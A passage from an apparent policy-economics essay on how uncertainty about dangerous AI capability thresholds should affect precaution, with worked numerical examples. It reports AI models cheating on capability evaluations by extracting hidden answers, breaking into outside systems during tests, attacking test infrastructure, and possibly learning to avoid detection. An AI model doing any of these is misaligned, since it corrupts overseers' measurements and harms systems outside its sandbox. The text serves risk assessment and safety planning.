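Other thresholds seem further away. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, treats Claude Opus 5.5 as past the CB-1 threshold for chemical and biological weapons but short of the next, CB-2. A CB-1 model can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, while a CB-2 model can substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons.

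The distance to the dangerous level is easier to measure for AI research, because Anthropic gives figures for it. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8 percent on an internal test of engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score 85 percent. Suppose an evaluator's beliefs about the dangerous score follow a bell curve centred on 85. Widening the curve raises the probability density at 55.8 until the standard deviation reaches 29 points. Doubling the standard deviation from 10 to 20 points raises that density about twelvefold, from 0.06 to 0.7 percent per point, so in this area more uncertainty is a reason for more caution.

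### What a developer can take back

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face break-in after the incident. A developer who runs a model on her own servers can withdraw it quickly, which won't undo a break-in but can prevent the next one. If the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) have been published or stolen, other people can keep using their copies.

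Suppose a model does a fixed amount of harm every month, nobody finds a defence, and the discount rate is 5 percent a year. The loss is one month of harm if the developer withdraws the model after a month, but if the weights are public, the model can't be withdrawn and the loss has a present value of 240 months of harm. The turning width, beyond which more uncertainty reduces optimal precaution, is proportional to the loss, so it is 240 times as large for the published model.

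Losing control of an AI system could mean either kind of loss. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that definitions differ on whether people could regain control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible, while the International AI Safety Report describes a situation with no clear path back. Stix and colleagues distinguish deviations, "bounded" losses of control and "strict" losses of control. Deviations are fairly easy to contain. People can contain bounded losses only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Strict losses are permanent and could include human extinction.

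Wide uncertainty might justify less caution about temporary deviations, but a developer may not know whether crossing a threshold would cause a temporary deviation or a permanent loss. If 99 crossings in 100 would each cause a temporary loss of 10 units and the other would cause a permanent loss of 10,000, the average loss is about 110 units. The permanent case contributes 100 of those units, so it is most of the reason for caution.

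A developer can make more of the potential losses recoverable by releasing a model in stages. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities before offering those abilities more widely. If something goes wrong with a small group, the developer can still withdraw access with moderate losses, so a bolder step may be reasonable.

### Not knowing how capable a model is

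Unlike a lake manager, who can measure phosphorus, an AI developer may not know how capable her model is. In June 2026, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

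When METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, the estimate was about 11 hours (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). When it discarded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours). When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust.

Suppose everyone knew that danger began at a horizon of exactly one working month, or about 167 hours. The first estimate would put the model almost four doublings below the threshold, the second just over one doubling below it, and the third above it. Uncertainty about the model's own position, like Perrier's random parameter, can also lower the local density.

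Experience reduces the two kinds of uncertainty by different amounts. The aquifer planner can rule out every depth she has safely passed as the threshold. A developer who can't measure a model's capability learns that this model has been safe so far, but not what capability level she has shown to be safe, so she learns less about the next model.

More testing doesn't always settle the question. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that when chemistry experts rated how much Claude Mythos 5.1 helped, on a scale from 0 to 4, two judged it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and a third gave it 0. Anthropic also classified a test of online influence campaigns as inconclusive, partly because the test appeared to be too easy for the model. MCNAIR, in a review of the public evidence, notes that most of the case for placing Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 depends on weaknesses people found when testing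 it by hand.

Good behaviour can be ambiguous too. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the models could have learned to avoid detection.

Even so, METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Evaluators can reach a conclusion despite a poor measurement if the model is far enough from the threshold.

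### Incidents that surface months later

OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in a week after it happened. Anthropic took longer to find one of its own incidents. On 30 July 2026, it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, it found a fourth, from January, in records that its first search had missed. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its automated filters against chemical and biological misuse.

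Delays like these make survival so far weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a developer starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that her latest model has triggered something serious, and such events take seven months on average to come to light. If she has seen no sign of one after two months, she should still put the probability at 43 percent. If such events took a week on average to come to light, the probability would be close to zero. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September, so a developer may have to decide about the next model before she knows much about the last one.

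At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the average delay of seven months reduces the present value of the loss by only about 3 percent.

This is the legacy that Liski and Salanié describe. Its effect depends on whether the developer can still limit the damage. A developer who hosts the model can search its records, restrict its access and warn victims, so a larger legacy is a reason for caution. If the weights are already public and further restraint would achieve little, a larger legacy can lead to fatalism.

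All these incidents were small compared with a catastrophe, and people would notice many catastrophes immediately. But they might not notice that a model's weights had been stolen, or that an important computer system had a backdoor, until someone used the weights or the backdoor.

### How wide beliefs have to be

If the possible thresholds are uniformly distributed, further widening their range reduces precaution only once the range extends more than D/(2g) on either side of its middle, where D is the loss from crossing the threshold and g is the gain from one more unit of capability. If g is 1 percent of D, that distance is 50 units.

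If a unit is one month of AI progress and the catastrophe would end all future income, a month is worth 1 percent of the loss when it permanently raises world income by 1 percent. That would mean growth of almost 13 percent a year from AI alone. Even then, wider uncertainty reduces optimal precaution only if the possible danger dates span more than eight years. If earlier levels have proved safe, the middle of that range must also be more than four years away. Someone who expects the dangerous level sooner than that can't use a symmetric range to argue for less caution.

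The range has to be even wider if growth is slower. If AI adds 1 percent a year to world income, a month is worth about 0.08 percent of the loss, and the turning width is 600 months, or 50 years, on either side.

The conclusion changes for smaller losses. If an incident causes a loss equal to the gains from three months of progress, the turning width is only about six weeks, and nobody can locate a dangerous capability level that precisely. For incidents of this size, uncertainty may be a good reason to continue development and deal with the damage when it occurs.

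### Safeguards when nobody can rule out a crossing

In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 was capable enough to require its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, so it applied them, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). It had designed these safeguards partly for the risk of biological weapons. It also released later models under ASL-3, including Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.5. Anthropic still finds it hard to say with full confidence whether any model has passed the CB-1 threshold, but it treats the more capable ones as if they had.

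Such a rule depends on the total probability that the model has crossed the threshold. Suppose the expected threshold is 10 units away, beliefs about its location follow a bell curve, and safeguards are mandatory once the crossing probability exceeds 5 percent. The table compares this rule with the local-density rule, which uses a break-even density of 2 percent per unit.

| Standard deviation of beliefs | Crossing probability | Are safeguards mandatory? | Is a small step back worthwhile? |
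|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.04% | No | No |
| 6 | 4.8% | No | No |
| 10 | 16% | Yes | Yes |
| 20 | 31% | Yes | No |
| 40 | 40% | Yes | No |

Safeguards become mandatory when the standard deviation exceeds about 6 units and stay mandatory at all higher values. The small step back stops being worthwhile at about 17 units.

The last two rows don't show that the safeguard rule is irrational, because safeguards and a step back do different things. A small step back helps only if the threshold lies within that step. A filter against weapons requests helps wherever below the model's current level the threshold lies. If a safeguard prevents a share q of the loss L and costs C, it is worthwhile when

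F(x) > C/(qL),

where F(x) is the crossing probability. A 5 percent trigger is therefore exactly right if safeguards cost 5 percent of the loss they would prevent. As long as the expected threshold lies ahead, a wider spread makes safeguards more valuable even where it makes a small retreat less so.

A fixed trigger is too strict if the safeguards are burdensome or don't work well. OpenAI expects Astra's protections to slow or stop some legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic's filters also block some harmless requests. If tests remain poor, a company might never be able to rule out a crossing and would have to keep such restrictions in place indefinitely. The trigger is too lax when the loss is so great that even a 1 percent chance of it would justify the safeguards.

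The rule can also differ from the optimum if it requires a developer to stop instead of adding safeguards. At a standard deviation of 20, it would make her stop even though a small retreat isn't worthwhile. Whether stopping altogether is better depends on the full loss and the benefits of continuing, not just on the local density.

The safeguard rule also gives developers a better incentive. If wide uncertainty justified less caution, a company could justify taking fewer precautions by testing less. If it has to add safeguards until it can rule out crossing the threshold, it benefits from better tests. But it also benefits from overstating its confidence, so someone else should check its evidence. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim in February 2026 that the risk from automated research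 was very low.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, discuss rules that tie specific measures to capability thresholds. They describe these rules as tripwires because nobody has to predict when a model will reach the threshold. They also warn that thresholds differ between companies, that nobody can reliably confirm a crossing, and that commercial rivalry tends to override voluntary restraint. Companies can also revise the thresholds. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold in 2026 and called the change a clarification.

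### When the new possibilities are mostly bad

The argument for less caution assumes that wider uncertainty extends equally towards nearer and more distant thresholds. New evidence about AI may instead mainly make nearer thresholds seem more likely. Both of METR's alternative ways of counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating gave higher estimates of the model's capability than its standard method, which would put the model closer to any given danger level. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from unintended model behaviour from "very low" to "low" and attributed the change to increased uncertainty. But the recent break-ins that made it less certain were also evidence of greater risk.

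Suppose a developer at capability level 45 thinks the dangerous level is equally likely to lie anywhere from 50 to 90. By her estimate, she can safely advance one more unit. If new evidence extends the range down to 45, that unit carries a 2.2 percent risk, and she should stop if the loss would outweigh 45 units of progress.

Evidence can also suggest that the threshold is higher. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. If such results hold outside the test, they are a reason to expect the dangerous capability level to be higher for models trained like Astra. A developer who then takes less precaution is responding to the higher expected threshold, and the added uncertainty may have little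 effect on that choice.

### Several thresholds at once

AI developers also face more than one dangerous capability level. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but below High in AI self-improvement.

Suppose three independent thresholds are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 50 − w and 50 + w. Each threshold's average position is 50 whatever the value of w, but the average position of the nearest one is 50 − w/2, which is 30 when w = 40. Wider uncertainty about each threshold therefore brings the first danger closer on average.

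If each crossing causes a separate loss of D, the expected loss from the first step into the range and the turning width for that step are both three times as large as with one threshold. If a unit of capability is worth 1 percent of one loss, the turning width rises from 50 to 150 units. More uncertainty can still reduce precaution, but only at a much wider spread.

A defender of faster development could reply that a general slowdown gives up a lot to deal with three separate dangers, when developers can restrict biology or cybersecurity requests and leave most other uses alone. This is a good argument for targeted safeguards where they work. It is less convincing for loss of control, because a model may cause harm without a user asking for it.

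### What a month of waiting can buy

In the opening argument, holding back permanently gives up one unit of capability, but a developer can also wait and take the step later. OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a firm conclusion about Astra. The model had scored perfectly on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that it might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws. Experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both.

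Suppose a developer has a finished model and believes there is a probability p that it has crossed the dangerous level. If it has, releasing it without safeguards causes a loss of 50 units. Adding safeguards prevents that loss but uses 5 units. A month of testing uses 1 unit and reveals whether the model needs safeguards. Her expected loss is 50p if she releases the model at once, 5 if she adds safeguards immediately, and 1 + 5p if she tests first. Testing gives the lowest expected loss when p is between about 2 and 80 percent, so she should skip it only if she is already fairly sure whether the model is dangerous.

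The value of waiting depends on how informative the tests are. If their results are as ambiguous as METR's three estimates, the month may be wasted. In that case, she should add safeguards if p is above 10 percent and otherwise release the model. Tests before release are also better at showing what a model can do than how much capability the outside world can withstand.

Waiting can also help if the developer uses the time to improve her safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of requests meant to get around its cybersecurity restrictions, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. As in Gan's model, a delay is more valuable when safety work progresses during it.

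Gathering information can itself be dangerous. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation. Anthropic's first three incidents also happened during evaluations, when a misconfigured test environment gave the models internet access (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). A developer who wants to learn how close her model is to a dangerous capability level therefore has to isolate her tests well enough that the model can demonstrate its capabilities without harming anyone outside.
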